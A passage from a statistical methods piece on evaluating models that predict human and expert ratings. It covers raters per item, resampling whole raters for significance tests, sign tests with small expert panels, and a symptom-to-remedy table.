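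On conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the difference in accuracy between two models had a p-value of 0.019 with 5,000 ratings when the test picked raters afresh, and 0.045 when it kept raters together. When the worse model was closer to the better one, the test that picked raters afresh found a significant difference with 25,000 ratings, but the test that kept them together found none even with 50,000.

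The number of raters needed per item also rose when the measure was the average error in the predicted distribution of labels. On the safety data, the best number rose from 40 to 100, the largest number tested. With a total of 1,000 ratings, that means rating 10 conversations instead of 25. On comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000. For four of the eight measures, including accuracy, the total rose from 500 to 2,500. For accuracy, though, the best number of raters per item stayed at 40 on the safety data and at one on the toxicity data.

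These exact numbers won't carry over to expert panels. The worse model in the simulations made random errors, and few teams could pay 100 mathematicians to read each proof. But the direction of the effect should carry over, because most experts on a panel rate many solutions.

The remedy for a large panel is to resample whole raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and to resample solutions too if others could have been chosen. Raj resampled people this way and found a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4% for the gain on PRISM. With a small panel, calculating the gain for each expert separately is clearer. If one model predicts all five experts better than another does, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. For six out of six, the p-value is 0.03. So a panel of five can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, however many solutions its members rate.

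### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-rater models fit old ratings well but predict new ones worse than the global model does | Too few ratings per expert | Use partial pooling, or the global model until more ratings arrive |
| Individual terms reduce score error but don't improve the ordering | Experts differ in strictness or spacing | Keep one shared ranking and calibrate each expert's scores |
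| Another expert's terms predict equally well | The individual terms contain no personal information | Drop them, and collect repeat ratings to see whether any stable disagreement exists |
| The model predicts individuals well but the panel's decision badly | It averages the wrong people, or its errors fall on contested solutions | Combine only the panel's members and test the decision itself |
| The judge agrees with one group of raters but not another | The groups judge different things | Choose the group that fits the decision and report each one separately |
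| The judge beats the human agreement figure | The experts disagree a great deal | Check the judge against outcomes or other outside evidence |
| A significant gain disappears when each expert's ratings stay together | A few experts supplied most of the evidence | Recruit more experts before adding more solutions |
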